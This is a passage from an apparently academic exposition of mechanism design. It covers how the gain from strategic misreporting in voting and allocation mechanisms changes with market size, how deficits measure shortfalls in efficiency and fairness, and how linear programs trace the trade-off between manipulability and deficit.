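As the number of participants grows, the gain from lying shrinks to zero under some mechanisms but stays the same under others, and the worst-case measure ε can even rise. We would expect the gain to shrink because one ballot in a million rarely changes an election, and one family rarely affects whether a school fills up.

### Ties in a large electorate

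With three voters and three alternatives, Uniform Plurality has a manipulability of 1/3. Now suppose that, of 101 voters, 50 rank b first, 50 rank c first, and the last ranks a over b over c. If the last voter is honest, b and c tie and each wins with probability 1/2. If that voter puts b first instead, b wins for certain, so the chance that one of the voter's true top two choices wins rises from 1/2 to 1.

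For any number of voters from four up, ε is exactly 1/2, because votes can be split evenly in an electorate of any size and one vote can turn a tie into a win or a win into a tie. If ties are broken by a fixed order instead of a coin toss, one vote can change the winner outright, so ε is 1.

### How likely a tie is

Voters who don't know how others will vote can't be sure of a tie. Carroll therefore uses the compromise described earlier, in which a voter believes that the N others draw their ballots independently from one distribution. He defines susceptibility as the largest expected gain under any such belief.

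Under plurality with a fixed tie-breaking order that puts b first, a voter who ranks a over c over b and cares almost only about keeping b out can gain by voting for c instead of a. If there are N other voters, with N even, and each independently votes for b or c with equal probability, this changes the result only when they split exactly evenly. The probability of an even split is C(N, N/2)/2^N, which is close to √(2/(πN)). It falls as 1/√N because the number of votes for b typically differs from N/2 by about (√N)/2, so the probability is spread over a range of outcomes whose width grows with √N.

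| Other voters | Chance of an exact tie if each votes for b with probability 50% | The same with probability 51% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 25% |
| 100 | 8.0% | 7.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.80% | 0.11% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.08% | about 10^−90 |

Carroll's measure uses the first of these two columns because it is based on the belief that makes lying most profitable. If one alternative has even a slight lead, the chance of a tie falls much faster.

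More alternatives can make ties more likely. With M alternatives, two front-runners, b and c, can lead with only slightly more than 1/M of the votes each. The gap between them depends on only about 2N/M ballots, so it varies less, and the chance that b trails c by exactly one vote is about ½√(M/(πN)). With 20 alternatives and 10,000 other voters, that is 1.3%. Carroll also proves an upper bound for plurality, so with a fixed number of alternatives the gain from manipulation shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

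The same calculation works for the Borda count. Suppose there are ten alternatives, and the other voters all put b and c in the top two places, in either order with equal probability. A voter whose true ranking puts b directly above c adds one point to b's lead over c by voting honestly, and nine points by ranking b first and c last. b's lead from the other ballots is always even, so the lie changes the result when that lead is −2, −4, −6 or −8. Each of these is about as likely as an exact tie, so the expected gain is about four times √(2/(πN)), or 3% with 10,000 other voters. As under plurality, the gain shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, but it is larger.

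Even when the expected gain from lying is small, honesty may not be attractive. In the plurality example, nobody else supports a, so an honest vote for a never changes the result, while a vote for c sometimes does. Lying is therefore at least as good as honesty whatever the others do, in an electorate of any size. Either ballot matters less as the electorate grows, but a voter who votes to influence the result still has a reason to choose c.

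### How fast the gain can fall

A designer can't make the gain from lying arbitrarily small in a large election without giving something up. *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (2014) compares two results on this limit. Birrell and Pass showed that randomised rules can keep the worst-case gain to the order of 1/n with n voters, but that Gibbard's impossibility result returns if the gain must shrink faster than 1/n². Carroll showed that, for rules without lotteries and voters with independent beliefs, a similar impossibility applies if the gain must shrink faster than 1/n^(3/2). With 10,000 voters, these three rates are 0.0001, 0.00000001 and 0.000001 respectively, up to constant factors.

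*The Geometry of Manipulation* shows that the share of profiles at which someone can gain by lying can't fall exponentially as the number of voters, n, grows. The result covers rules without lotteries that treat alternatives alike and aren't close to a dictatorship. With at least four alternatives and all profiles equally likely, the share falls no faster than 1/n³, up to a constant. The constant is so small that the guaranteed share is below 10^−28 with four alternatives and 100 voters, so the bound doesn't show how common manipulable profiles are in practice.

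### Counting the gain in votes

Berker and colleagues measure manipulability by how many honest votes a lie can be worth, which reverses the comparison between plurality and Borda. That worth grows with the number of voters under plurality but not under Borda. Under instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the alternative with the fewest first-place votes, it is n − 1 with n voters, so a single lie can be worth 100 honest votes when there are 101 voters.

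Berker and colleagues prove that this growth comes from always electing an alternative that more than half of the voters rank first. For any rule that does this and treats voters equally, the number is at least about n/2. This covers every rule that always elects the Condorcet winner. Borda avoids the growth because it does not always elect the favourite of a narrow majority.

Plurality can be less manipulable than Borda even in small groups. When five committee members choose among ten candidates, a lie is worth up to eight honest votes under Borda but only two under plurality. Berker and colleagues show that, among rules that award points by rank, either Borda or plurality always has the lowest maximum.

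The measures disagree because Carroll's accounts for how rarely a lie matters, while Berker and colleagues consider only the profile where a lie matters most. Carroll's measure is probably more useful for designing a national election, where voters know roughly how others will vote but not the exact count.

### Probabilistic Serial with many copies

As the number of agents in an allocation problem grows, there may be more copies of the same objects, such as seats at a school, or more distinct objects, such as flats. The first case is much more favourable to approximate strategyproofness.

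In the three-agent PS example, the gain from lying shrinks as copies are added. If each agent is replaced by k agents with the same ranking, and there are k copies of each object, an honest agent of the first type, who ranks a over b over c, still gets a with probability 3/4 and c with probability 1/4. If one such agent falsely lists b first, b runs out slightly earlier, and a runs out at time (3k + 2)/(4k + 2) instead of 3/4. The agent's chance of getting a or b rises by the difference, 1/(8k + 4), but its chance of getting a falls.

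| Copies of each object | Rise in the chance of a or b | Fall in the chance of a | Lying pays if b is worth more than this share of a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.036 | 0.39 | 0.917 |
| 10 | 0.012 | 0.46 | 0.975 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.9975 |

If c is worth 0, the threshold in the last column is 1 − 1/(4k). An agent who values b 0.9 times as much as a gains from this lie when there are one or two copies of each object, but loses when there are three or more.

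Kojima and Manea (2010), in *Incentives in the probabilistic serial mechanism*, prove this in general. For a fixed set of object types and a fixed utility function, truth-telling is a best choice under PS once there are enough copies of each type, whatever the number of other agents and whatever they report. The gain from misreporting is then exactly zero, not just close to it. The number of copies needed depends on the agent's utility function, and no number is enough for every utility function. In the example, truth-telling is a best choice for an agent who values b 0.99 times as much as a only if there are at least 25 copies of each.

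The degree of strategyproofness captures this progress in one number, which measures how weakly agents can prefer each object to the next while honesty remains safe. Mennle and Seuken computed it exactly for PS in settings with up to 16 agents and four objects. As agents and copies increase, it rises from the earlier values of 3/4 with three objects and 1/2 with four. They report that Daniel Abächerli proved in 2017, in a master's thesis they supervised, that the degree tends to 1. This result covers at once all agents whose preferences satisfy a given bound, while Kojima and Manea's theorem applies to one utility function at a time.

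### Why the Boston mechanism doesn't improve

Extra copies of the objects don't help the adaptive Boston mechanism in the same way. Mennle and Seuken found that its degree of strategyproofness was 1/2 with three objects and 3, 6 or 9 agents, and 1/3 with four objects and 4 or 8 agents.

One example shows that the degree can't rise above these values at any size. Let 3k agents all rank a over b over c, with k copies of each object. As in the earlier example with three agents, an agent who lists b first gets it for certain, which raises its chance of getting a or b from 2/3 to 1. This holds for every k, and if c is worth 0, the agent gains by lying whenever b is worth more than half as much as a. With four objects and 4k agents who all rank a over b over c over d, the agent gains if b is worth more than (1 + c)/3, where a is worth 1 and d is worth 0. This threshold is close to 1/3 when c is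 worth almost nothing.

Under PS, an agent gains from misreporting by changing when objects run out, and one agent among thousands hardly affects that. Under Boston, an agent gains by applying to a school that still has free seats, which works even if the agent has no influence on anyone else's chances.

### Strategyproofness in the large

Azevedo and Budish (2017), in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, propose testing whether truth-telling is best for an agent who treats a mechanism's "prices" as fixed. These are ordinary prices in an auction, and statistics that play a similar role in an allocation mechanism, such as the times at which objects run out under the probabilistic serial (PS) mechanism.

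In an auction of many identical items where all winners pay the same market-clearing price, a small bidder can't move the price much, so it does well to bid its true value. If winners instead pay their own bids, even the smallest bidder gains by bidding below its true value.

Strategyproofness in the large weakens strategyproofness in two ways. Agents may still gain by lying in a finite market, as long as the gain shrinks to zero as the market grows. The gain is also measured in expectation, at the interim stage, when agents know their own preferences but not the others' reports. Agents believe that the others' reports are independent draws from one distribution, and the expected gain must vanish for every such distribution that gives each possible report a positive probability. This requirement is weaker than approximate strategyproofness, which limits the gain for every possible set of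 reports, but stronger than requiring honesty to be nearly optimal under one particular shared belief.

PS passes the test. Mennle and Seuken show that it also passes a stricter version, in which the gain from misreporting for any given utility function must vanish as the number of participants grows, whatever the others report and not just on average over their reports.

Plurality voting with a fixed number of alternatives passes only the interim version, because ties become rare as the number of voters grows but remain possible. The adaptive Boston mechanism fails both versions. Suppose 90% of the other agents are expected to rank a over b over c, with the remaining 10% spread evenly over the other five rankings. In a large market with equally many copies of each object, an agent who also ranks a over b over c can still raise their chance of getting a or b by about 0.31 by listing b first.

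A mechanism can pass the test even if agents can gain from an obvious lie. For example, the earlier mechanism that gives agents their reported last choice with probability 1/n passes because an agent gains at most 1/n by lying. A designer who uses the test should therefore also check the degree of strategyproofness.

Azevedo and Budish argue that strategyproofness in the large is a good second-best when exact strategyproofness requires giving up too much. Their main argument is that, under a continuity condition, a mechanism that works well only if agents play a strategic equilibrium can be turned into one that is strategyproof in the large and gives nearly the same outcomes in large markets. The new mechanism asks agents for their true preferences, computes the distribution of these preferences, and then plays the equilibrium strategy on each agent's behalf. In a large market, one report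 barely changes the distribution, so agents have almost no reason to lie.

A designer who imposes this requirement can therefore get the same outcomes as equilibrium play without asking agents to predict each other's behaviour. But a mechanism based only on rankings may not be able to do this. Under the Boston mechanism, an agent's best strategy depends on how much they prefer one school to another, so a mechanism that replaces it must collect utilities as well as rankings.

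### When RSD and PS become the same

PS's advantage over RSD also shrinks as the number of copies of each object grows. In the earlier profile, half the agents rank a, b, c, d and the other half rank b, a, c, d. With 4k agents and k copies of each object, RSD gives all copies of a and b to the first 2k agents in the random order. If these agents are split evenly between the two types, they all get their favourite. Otherwise, some agents of the more common type among them take copies of the other type's favourite.

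Each agent's chance of getting its second choice falls from 8.3% with one copy of each object to 3.1% with 10 copies, 1.0% with 100 and 0.3% with 1,000. Under PS this chance is zero. The difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, where k is the number of copies of each object, because random fluctuations grow more slowly than the number of participants. Ties become rare in large elections for the same reason.

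Yeon-Koo Che and Fuhito Kojima proved in 2010 that RSD and PS become equivalent as the number of copies of each object type grows, so, as Wang and colleagues point out, the inefficiency of RSD and the incentive problem of PS disappear together. Qingmin Liu and Marek Pycia extend the result in *Ordinal Efficiency, Fairness, and Incentives*. They show that, under some regularity conditions, all mechanisms give nearly the same assignment in large markets if they treat equals equally, are nearly ordinally efficient and leave participants almost nothing to gain by lying.

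When there are many copies of each object, RSD and PS differ little in ordinal efficiency, envy or incentives. RSD is probably the better default because it is exactly strategyproof and easier to explain.

Adding participants doesn't remove the trade-off between strategyproofness and rank efficiency. When the three-agent profile is scaled up by k, PS gives 7/4 first choices per three agents at every size and RSD approaches the same number, while a rank-value mechanism gives 2. Getting those extra first choices still requires a mechanism that rewards lying.

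### Markets with many distinct objects

The results for PS assume a fixed list of object types with many copies of each. Dormitory rooms and subsidised flats often don't meet this assumption, because each has its own floor, size and location. Wang and colleagues construct an example with n agents and n different objects in which the gain from lying increases as the market grows.

Agents 1 and 2 rank the objects in order from 1 to n. All other agents rank object 1 last and the rest in the same order. Agent 1 values the first n/2 − 1 objects at almost 1 and the others at almost 0. If agent 1 reports honestly, it shares object 1 with agent 2 until time 1/2, by which time the other agents have eaten everything else it wants, so its expected utility is 1/2. If it instead leaves object 1 until after the other objects it wants, it gets a small share of each of those while agent 2 eats object 1 alone,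 and then shares what is left of object 1 with agent 2.

The gain from misreporting is (n − 4)/(4(n − 1)), which is 0.17 with 10 agents, 0.24 with 100 and close to 1/4 with 1,000. PS's ε therefore doesn't fall to zero as n grows when the objects are all different.

The incentive ratio of PS is at most 3/2 at every size where there are at least as many agents as objects, meaning that no lie can multiply an agent's expected utility by more than 3/2. The example approaches this limit. The proof considers the worst case, an agent who values some objects at almost 1 and the rest at almost 0. The agent's utility from reporting honestly is the time T at which the last of its good objects runs out. No lie can give it more than the time at which those objects would run out if it did not take part.

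Suppose T is below 1/2. Two agents need at least half a unit of time to finish an object, so whenever one of the good objects that agent 1 is eating runs out, at least two others are eating it too. If agent 1 is absent, these others can eat its share in at most half the time agent 1 would have taken. All the good objects therefore run out by 3T/2. If T is at least 2/3, the limit holds because utility can't exceed 1. Values of T from 1/2 up to 2/3 need a longer argument.

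Typical gains are much smaller. Wang and colleagues simulated markets with 8 to 20 agents and as many objects, drawing 10,000 sets of random rankings for each size. They gave the manipulator between two and six good objects and tried every order of those objects. The best lie raised its expected utility by only 2% to 6% on average. But for a fixed number of good objects, the average gain grew with the size of the market, so these simulations don't suggest that the problem disappears as markets grow when every object is unique.

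The simulations also draw every ranking independently, with all rankings equally likely, whereas real families often want the same schools. *Efficiency and Stability in Large Matching Markets* studies markets in which schools also have priorities over students. It shows that when preferences are correlated, standard mechanisms remain inefficient or unstable even as the market grows. An outcome is unstable if a student and a school would both prefer each other to what they got. The paper proposes a variant of deferred acceptance that avoids both problems in the limit and leaves almost nothing to gain by lying. This variant also performs well in a simulation based on New York City school choice data.

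In small markets, strategic behaviour can also undo the benefits that justify choosing PS. *An equilibrium analysis of the probabilistic serial mechanism* shows that an agent may gain by misreporting even when everyone else reports honestly. When agents reach an equilibrium by misreporting, the resulting assignment may be neither ordinally efficient nor envy-free, even if envy counts only when another agent's lottery dominates one's own. A designer with 30 unique rooms to assign therefore can't rely on the large-market results and should compute or simulate the gains from misreporting in that setting.

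## Scoring how far a mechanism falls short on efficiency or fairness

A designer may accept some manipulability to give more people their first choice or to make the outcome fairer. To decide whether this is worthwhile, the designer has to measure both how manipulable a mechanism is and how far it falls short of the other goal. Mennle and Seuken measure this shortfall by scoring every alternative and comparing the mechanism's expected score with the best score available.

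### The deficit

A desideratum function d gives each alternative a score between 0 and 1 at each preference profile, according to how well it serves the designer's goal. A lottery's score is the average of the alternatives' scores, weighted by their probabilities. If φ(j; P) is the probability that the mechanism φ gives to alternative j at profile P, then

deficit at P = (highest score of any alternative at P) − Σ d(j, P) × φ(j; P)

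A mechanism's deficit is its largest deficit at any profile, unless the designer chooses to average over profiles instead.

Suppose the goal is to elect the alternative that the most voters rank first, so that an alternative's score is its share of first places. If three voters have first choices a, a and b, the scores of a, b and c are 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Random Dictatorship elects a with probability 2/3 and b with probability 1/3, so its expected score is 4/9 + 1/9 = 5/9. The best score is 6/9, so the deficit is 1/9. Random Dictatorship has no deficit when the three voters all agree or all differ on their first choice, which are the only other cases.

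No strategyproof mechanism has a lower worst-case deficit for this goal. Suppose the voters rank a > b > c, a > c > b and b > c > a. Alternative b has one first, one second and one last place, so the unilateral part of any anonymous, neutral and strategyproof rule elects it with probability 1/3. The duple part also elects b with probability 1/3, because b beats c by two votes to one and loses to alternative a by the same margin. Even if a gets all the remaining probability, the expected score is only 5/9.

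Now suppose the goal is to avoid alternatives that voters rank last, so an alternative's score is the share of voters who don't rank it last. With rankings a > b > c, a > b > c and c > b > a, the scores of a, b and c are 2/3, 1 and 1/3. Random Dictatorship never elects b, and its expected score is 5/9, so its deficit is 4/9. Random Duple elects a with probability 2/3 and b with probability 1/3. Its expected score is 7/9, so its deficit is 2/9, which Mennle and Seuken prove is the lowest possible for a strategyproof mechanism.

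The table gives both deficits for three voters and three alternatives. The averages treat all 216 profiles as equally likely.

| Mechanism | Plurality goal, worst case | Plurality goal, average | Veto goal, worst case | Veto goal, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Dictatorship | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| Random Duple | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Uniform Plurality | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
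| Uniform Veto | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform draw that ignores the ballots | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.26 |

Brandt and colleagues use the uniform draw as a threshold because it ignores the votes, and a useful rule should do at least as well. Under the veto goal, Random Dictatorship does worse than the uniform draw in the worst case but much better on average.

### Worst case or average, absolute or relative

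The worst-case deficit is the natural choice when the designer knows nothing about the voters' preferences. If the same mechanism will run many times for different groups, and the designer knows roughly how their preferences are distributed, Mennle and Seuken suggest the ex-ante deficit, which weights each profile's deficit by its probability. It can distinguish mechanisms that have the same worst-case deficit. For example, a rule that draws a random voter and elects their first or second choice with equal probability has a worst-case veto deficit of 2/9, the same as Random Duple, but its average deficit is 0.15, compared with 0.09 for Random Duple.

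An average score is only as reliable as the assumed distribution of profiles, and it can hide a bad result at a rare profile. A worst-case score can depend entirely on a profile that never occurs.

The designer can also divide the deficit by the gap between the highest and lowest scores at the profile. This relative deficit treats narrow leads and landslides alike. Suppose 34 of 100 voters rank a first, 33 rank b first and 33 rank c first. A uniform draw has an absolute plurality deficit of only 0.007, because a leads by 0.01. Its relative deficit is 2/3, because the draw picks b or c two times out of three. A relative deficit is the ordinary deficit for a rescaled score, (d − lowest)/(highest − lowest), so the same theory covers both.

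### Turning common goals into scores

**Condorcet consistency.** A Condorcet winner scores 1 and every other alternative scores 0, so the deficit is the probability of not electing the Condorcet winner. If a profile has no Condorcet winner, every lottery has a deficit of 0. With three voters and three alternatives, the deficit is 1/3 for Random Duple and 2/3 for Random Dictatorship. Brandt and colleagues also consider the randomised Borda rule, which elects each alternative with probability proportional to its Borda score. This rule is strategyproof too, and its deficit in the same setting is 5/9.

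For **Pareto optimality**, undominated alternatives score 1 and dominated ones score 0. The deficit is the total probability of the dominated alternatives, whereas Brandt and colleagues limit the probability of each one separately, and the two measures can differ a lot. If everyone submits the same ranking of ten alternatives, Random Duple gives each dominated alternative at most an 18% chance, but it elects some dominated alternative 80% of the time.

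In allocation, this score depends on the lottery over complete assignments, not just on each agent's chances. In the earlier example, two of the four agents rank a, b, c, d and the other two rank b, a, c, d. RSD gives each agent a 1/12 chance of its second choice and never produces an inefficient assignment, so it scores 1. Another lottery gives every agent the same chances, but with probability 1/6 it assigns b to one of the first two agents and a to one of the other two. Those two agents would want to swap, so this lottery scores only 5/6.

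**Egalitarian fairness.** An alternative's worst rank is the lowest place any agent gives it. An alternative scores 1 if no other has a better worst rank, and 0 otherwise. With the rankings a > b > c, a > b > c and c > b > a, only b scores 1, because nobody ranks it last. Random Dictatorship has a deficit of 1 here, and Random Duple has a deficit of 2/3. This score doesn't distinguish a near miss from a terrible result. A designer who cares about the difference can use a graded score that falls steadily as the worst rank gets worse.

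**Rank value.** An assignment's score is its total points, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose first, second and third choices are worth 2, 1 and 0 points. At the three-agent profile used earlier to compare allocation mechanisms, the best assignment totals 5 points, Boston 4.5, RSD 4.33 and PS 4.25. PS therefore has a larger deficit than RSD here, although PS is always ordinally efficient and RSD sometimes is not.

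**Stability.** An assignment scores 1 if it has no blocking pair, meaning a student and a school that both prefer each other to what they got, and 0 otherwise. In *The Cost of Strategy-Proofness in School Choice*, Ortega and Klein (2022) counted blocking pairs using 2015 data on 10,131 students and 244 secondary schools in Budapest. Deferred acceptance produced none, top trading cycles (in which students in effect trade their priorities at different schools) produced 7,177, and the rank-minimizing mechanism produced about 8,560. The yes-or-no score rates the last two equally, while the number of blocking pairs distinguishes them.

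**Imitating a target mechanism.** If a designer would use some target mechanism but for the risk of manipulation, each alternative's score can be the probability that the target chooses it. For the deterministic targets that Birrell and Pass study, the deficit is the probability of choosing a different alternative from the target. This score doesn't measure imitation properly when the target uses lotteries. For example, Random Dictatorship elects each alternative with probability equal to its share of first places, so using it as the target gives the plurality score. Under that score, Random Dictatorship has a deficit of 1/9 at imitating itself, and Uniform Plurality has none.

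The designer can combine two yes-or-no goals by giving each alternative the lower of its two scores if it must meet both goals, or the higher if one is enough.

### Goals that no score can express

A lottery's score is always the average of its parts' scores, so the score can't express a goal for which a mixture is better or worse than that average.

Ordinal efficiency is one such goal. In the four-agent example, one assignment gives a, b, c and d to agents 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another gives them c, d, b and a. Both are ordinally efficient, because neither leaves room for a trade that would help someone and hurt nobody. But if a coin toss decides between them, agent 2 has a one-half chance of b and agent 4 a one-half chance of a. Each would prefer the other's chance, so the coin toss isn't ordinally efficient. Any score that gave both assignments 1 would also give the coin toss 1.

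Mixing can also increase fairness. If two families both prefer the same flat, either assignment leaves one family certain to get its second choice, while a coin toss gives each family a one-half chance of that. *Rawlsian Assignments* (Demeulemeester and Pereyra, 2025) proposes a rule for housing cooperatives based on this idea. The rule first minimises the highest probability with which any family gets the worst-ranked flats, then the next-highest probability, and so on. No desideratum function reproduces this comparison, because it would have to rate the coin toss above both of the assignments it mixes.

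Envy-freeness has the same problem. When three agents all rank a over b over c, every complete assignment leaves someone envious, but nobody is envious before a uniform random draw over those assignments.

### Imposing a goal as a constraint

A designer can instead require a property outright and minimise the deficit among the mechanisms that have it. This is practical for properties that can be written as linear inequalities in the probabilities, and envy-freeness is one of them. For every pair of agents i and j and every k, it requires that

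(i's chance of getting one of i's top k objects) ≥ (j's chance of getting one of i's top k objects)

With three agents and three objects, there are 12 inequalities at each profile. At the three-agent profile, RSD violates only the one that rules out agent 2 envying agent 1.

With 2, 1 and 0 points, requiring envy-freeness lowers the best score at this profile from 5 to 4.25, which PS achieves. *A rank-based refinement of ordinal efficiency* (Featherstone, 2011) proves that envy-freeness and rank efficiency are incompatible in general.

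Linear inequalities can't impose weak envy-freeness, which only rules out cases where another agent's lottery dominates one's own. Any mixture of two assignments that satisfy a set of linear inequalities also satisfies them, but a mixture of two weakly envy-free assignments may not be weakly envy-free. Linear inequalities can't impose ordinal efficiency for the same reason, as the coin toss between the two efficient assignments shows.

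Unanimity can be part of the score or a constraint. Scoring it doesn't guarantee it, because the mechanism with the lowest deficit may still violate it occasionally. As a constraint, it requires that whenever all voters share a first choice, every other alternative has probability zero.

Requiring unanimity raises the smallest deficit a strategyproof mechanism can achieve under the veto goal. Only random dictatorships are both strategyproof and unanimous, and the best of them, which draws the dictator uniformly, has a deficit of 4/9. Random Duple has a deficit of 2/9, but it isn't unanimous, because when all three voters rank a first, it elects another alternative with probability 1/3. Under the plurality goal, requiring unanimity doesn't raise the deficit, because Random Dictatorship is already the best strategyproof mechanism.

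### Why anonymity and neutrality are free

Suppose a mechanism always elects voter 3's first choice. If the voters' first choices are a, a and b, it elects b, and its plurality deficit is 1/3. Choosing that voter uniformly at random instead makes the mechanism anonymous and lowers the deficit to 1/9.

Mennle and Seuken show that any mechanism can be made symmetric without increasing its manipulability or its deficit, if the score doesn't depend on the names of voters or alternatives. We can make one copy of the mechanism for each way of reassigning the voters to its roles. All the copies have the same manipulability and deficit, since renaming the voters only changes which profile is the worst one. Choosing a copy at random gives an anonymous mechanism, which is no worse than the original on either measure because a mixture is never worse than the average of its parts. Renaming the alternatives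 makes the mechanism neutral in the same way.

The result doesn't hold if the score depends on names. For example, a council may prefer to keep a school at its current site unless most residents object, and a neutral mechanism can't favour that site. With an ex-ante deficit, the assumed distribution of preferences must not depend on names either. If the designer expects one alternative to be popular, a neutral mechanism may do worse than one that favours that alternative.

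### Whose loss counts

Every score involves a judgement about how to weigh one person's loss against another's gain. Featherstone illustrates this with five agents and five positions. One assignment gives agent 1 its first choice and the other four their second. Another gives agent 1 its second choice and the other four their first. Both are ordinally efficient, so ordinal efficiency doesn't rank one above the other. A rank-value score is higher for the second assignment, because it treats all agents' first choices as equally valuable.

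Featherstone argues that policymakers often think this way. After Harvard Business School used RSD to assign students to overseas programmes, administrators wanted to move some students out of an unpopular country by swapping them with others who minded it less. They gave up the idea when someone reminded them that they had promised students a strategyproof mechanism. Featherstone reports that a rank efficient mechanism could have placed over 15% more students in one of their top two countries out of 11, if students had ranked the countries truthfully.

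The points scale also affects which agents do badly. In the earlier example, 10, 6 and 0 points lead to an assignment in which no agent gets its last choice, while 10, 4 and 0 points lead to one in which two agents get their first choice and one gets its last.

Someone can also do very badly even when the average is good. Suppose 1,000 students rank 1,000 schools with one seat each, independently and at random. Under RSD, the average student gets roughly their sixth or seventh choice, but the last student to pick gets around their 500th choice on average. Ortega and Klein show that minimising the average rank keeps it below 2 in large markets of this kind, and that the worst-off student then gets about their tenth choice.

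They find a similar pattern in Budapest, where the average rank is 1.5 under the rank-minimizing mechanism and 1.9 under top trading cycles, and the worst ranks are about 6 and 14, respectively. These figures assume that students report the same rankings under both mechanisms. The averages also include only students who got a place, and the rank-minimizing mechanism left 2,559 students without one, 51 more than top trading cycles. A designer should therefore decide in advance how to score an unassigned student.

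Protecting the worst-off can mean that fewer people get their first choice. Demeulemeester and Pereyra compared their rule with PS using the preferences of families in 24 Uruguayan housing cooperatives. At least one family risked getting its least preferred flat in 22 cooperatives under PS and in three under their rule. But their rule gave fewer families their first choice. In every cooperative, more families preferred their lottery under the new rule than preferred their lottery under PS, though some families were worse off.

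## Computing the best trade-off for a given case

For a given score and given numbers of voters and alternatives, a computer can find the best mechanism. Mennle and Seuken formulate the problem as a linear program, which minimises one quantity subject to linear constraints and can be solved exactly with standard software. Solving it for several values of ε shows how much the deficit falls as more manipulability is allowed.

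### The linear program

A mechanism is defined by the probability f(j, P) that it gives each alternative j at each profile P. The program treats these probabilities and the deficit, D, as unknowns. For a chosen limit ε, it minimises D subject to three sets of constraints.

1. At every profile, the probabilities f(j, P) are at least 0 and add up to 1. Without this, the solution wouldn't be a mechanism.
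2. At every profile, D ≥ (highest score at P) − Σ d(j, P) × f(j, P). This keeps D at or above the deficit at each profile. Because the program makes D as small as possible, D ends up equal to the worst of these deficits.
3. For every agent, true ranking, lie, set of other reports and k, the lie raises the agent's chance of getting one of its true top k choices by at most ε. This is the finite test for ε.

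The program covers each profile separately, so the scores d(j, P) are fixed numbers and every constraint is linear in the unknowns. A designer who cares about the average deficit replaces the second set of constraints with one constraint on the average.

As an example of a constraint from the third set, suppose voter 1 truly ranks a > b > c but reports b > a > c, while the others report b > c > a and c > a > b. For k = 2, the lie must not add more than ε to the chance that a or b wins.

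With three voters and three alternatives, there are 6³ = 216 profiles and so 648 probabilities. Each voter has five possible lies at each profile, and k can be 1 or 2 (for k = 3 both chances equal 1), which makes 3 × 216 × 5 × 2 = 6,480 incentive constraints. A laptop can solve a program of this size easily, but the size grows very fast. With three voters and four alternatives, there are 55,296 probabilities and 2.9 million incentive constraints. With ten voters and three alternatives, there are 181 million probabilities and 6 billion incentive constraints.

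A designer can require unanimity, Pareto optimality or Condorcet consistency by adding equations that give probability 0 to every alternative that violates the property. If these requirements conflict with the limit on ε, the software reports that the program has no solution.

Solving the program at ε = 0 gives the best strategyproof mechanism as a table of 216 lotteries. It takes some work to see whether a familiar rule produces the table.

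### Mixing two mechanisms

A hybrid gives a designer new mechanisms without solving anything. The voters submit their rankings, and a weighted coin then decides whether mechanism φ (with probability 1 − β) or mechanism ψ (with probability β) picks the winner. Mennle and Seuken prove that neither the manipulability nor the deficit of a hybrid exceeds the weighted average of its parts:

ε(hybrid) ≤ (1 − β) × ε(φ) + β × ε(ψ)

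deficit(hybrid) ≤ (1 − β) × deficit(φ) + β × deficit(ψ)

For any agent, profile, lie and k, each probability under the hybrid is a weighted average of the probabilities under φ and ψ, so the rise in the agent's top-k chance is the same weighted average of the rises under φ and ψ. Those rises are at most ε(φ) and ε(ψ) respectively, so the hybrid's manipulability is at most the weighted average of ε(φ) and ε(ψ). The same argument, applied to each profile, gives the bound on the deficit.

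A hybrid can do better than the average of its parts because their worst cases may occur in different situations. In an extreme example from Mennle and Seuken, with one agent and three alternatives, mixing two manipulable mechanisms produces a strategyproof one. Both mechanisms depend only on how the agent orders b and c, and the goal is to elect the agent's first choice.

| Reported order of b and c | φ: chances of a, b, c | ψ: chances of a, b, c | Hybrid with β = 3/7 |
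|---|---|---|---|
| b over c | 0, 2/3, 1/3 | 5/9, 1/9, 1/3 | 5/21, 9/21, 7/21 |
| c over b | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/9, 5/9, 1/3 | 5/21, 9/21, 7/21 |

Under φ, an agent who ranks a > b > c can raise its chance of a from 0 to 1/3 by claiming to prefer c to b. Under ψ, the same lie lowers its chance of a from 5/9 to 1/9, while an agent who ranks a > c > b gains by claiming to prefer b to c. The manipulability is 1/3 for φ and 4/9 for ψ. In the hybrid the two effects cancel, so the report makes no difference and the manipulability is 0. The hybrid also has a lower deficit, 16/21 (0.76), than φ (1) or ψ (8/9).

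Nobody would use any of these three mechanisms, since a single agent should get its first choice. But the example shows that a designer can't work out a hybrid's manipulability from that of its parts alone, because the weighted average is only an upper limit.

### The shape of the frontier

The function δ(ε) gives the lowest deficit that any ε-approximately strategyproof mechanism can reach. The Pareto frontier is the curve of δ(ε) from ε = 0 to the smallest ε at which a deficit of zero is possible.

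The curve never rises, because a larger ε only loosens the constraints. It is also convex, which follows from the result on hybrids. For example, tossing a fair coin between the best mechanisms at limits 0.02 and 0.06 gives a hybrid whose manipulability is at most 0.04 and whose deficit is at most the average of their deficits. The best mechanism at 0.04 does at least as well, so δ(0.04) is at most the average of δ(0.02) and δ(0.06). The same reasoning works for any two limits and a coin with any bias, so the curve never lies above a straight line between two of its points.

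The first unit of manipulability therefore removes at least as much deficit as any later unit. For example, if an ε of 0.01 lowers the deficit by only 0.002, an ε of 0.1 can't lower it by more than 0.02, so there is little point in searching further. If a zero-deficit mechanism with a manipulability of 0.4 exists, a limit of 0.2 allows a mechanism with at most half the deficit of the best strategyproof one.

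Convexity doesn't guarantee that the first step is large, and the frontier can be a straight line, where every unit removes the same amount.

Mennle and Seuken prove that the frontier consists of finitely many straight pieces, which meet at values of ε they call supporting manipulability bounds. Between two neighbouring bounds, the optimal mechanisms are exactly the hybrids of a mechanism optimal at the lower bound and one optimal at the upper bound. A designer can therefore find the whole frontier by solving the program at each bound.

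The frontier consists of straight segments because a linear program that has a solution has one at a corner of the flat-sided region its constraints enclose. A corner is a point where enough constraints hold with equality to fix every unknown. Since ε appears only as the right-hand side of the incentive constraints, raising it shifts these sides outwards without tilting them. Each corner then moves in a straight line, and D changes at a constant rate. The rate can change only when a different set of constraints starts to determine the best corner. There are finitely many such sets because the program has finitely many constraints, so the frontier has finitely many bends.

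### A straight frontier: electing the most popular first choice

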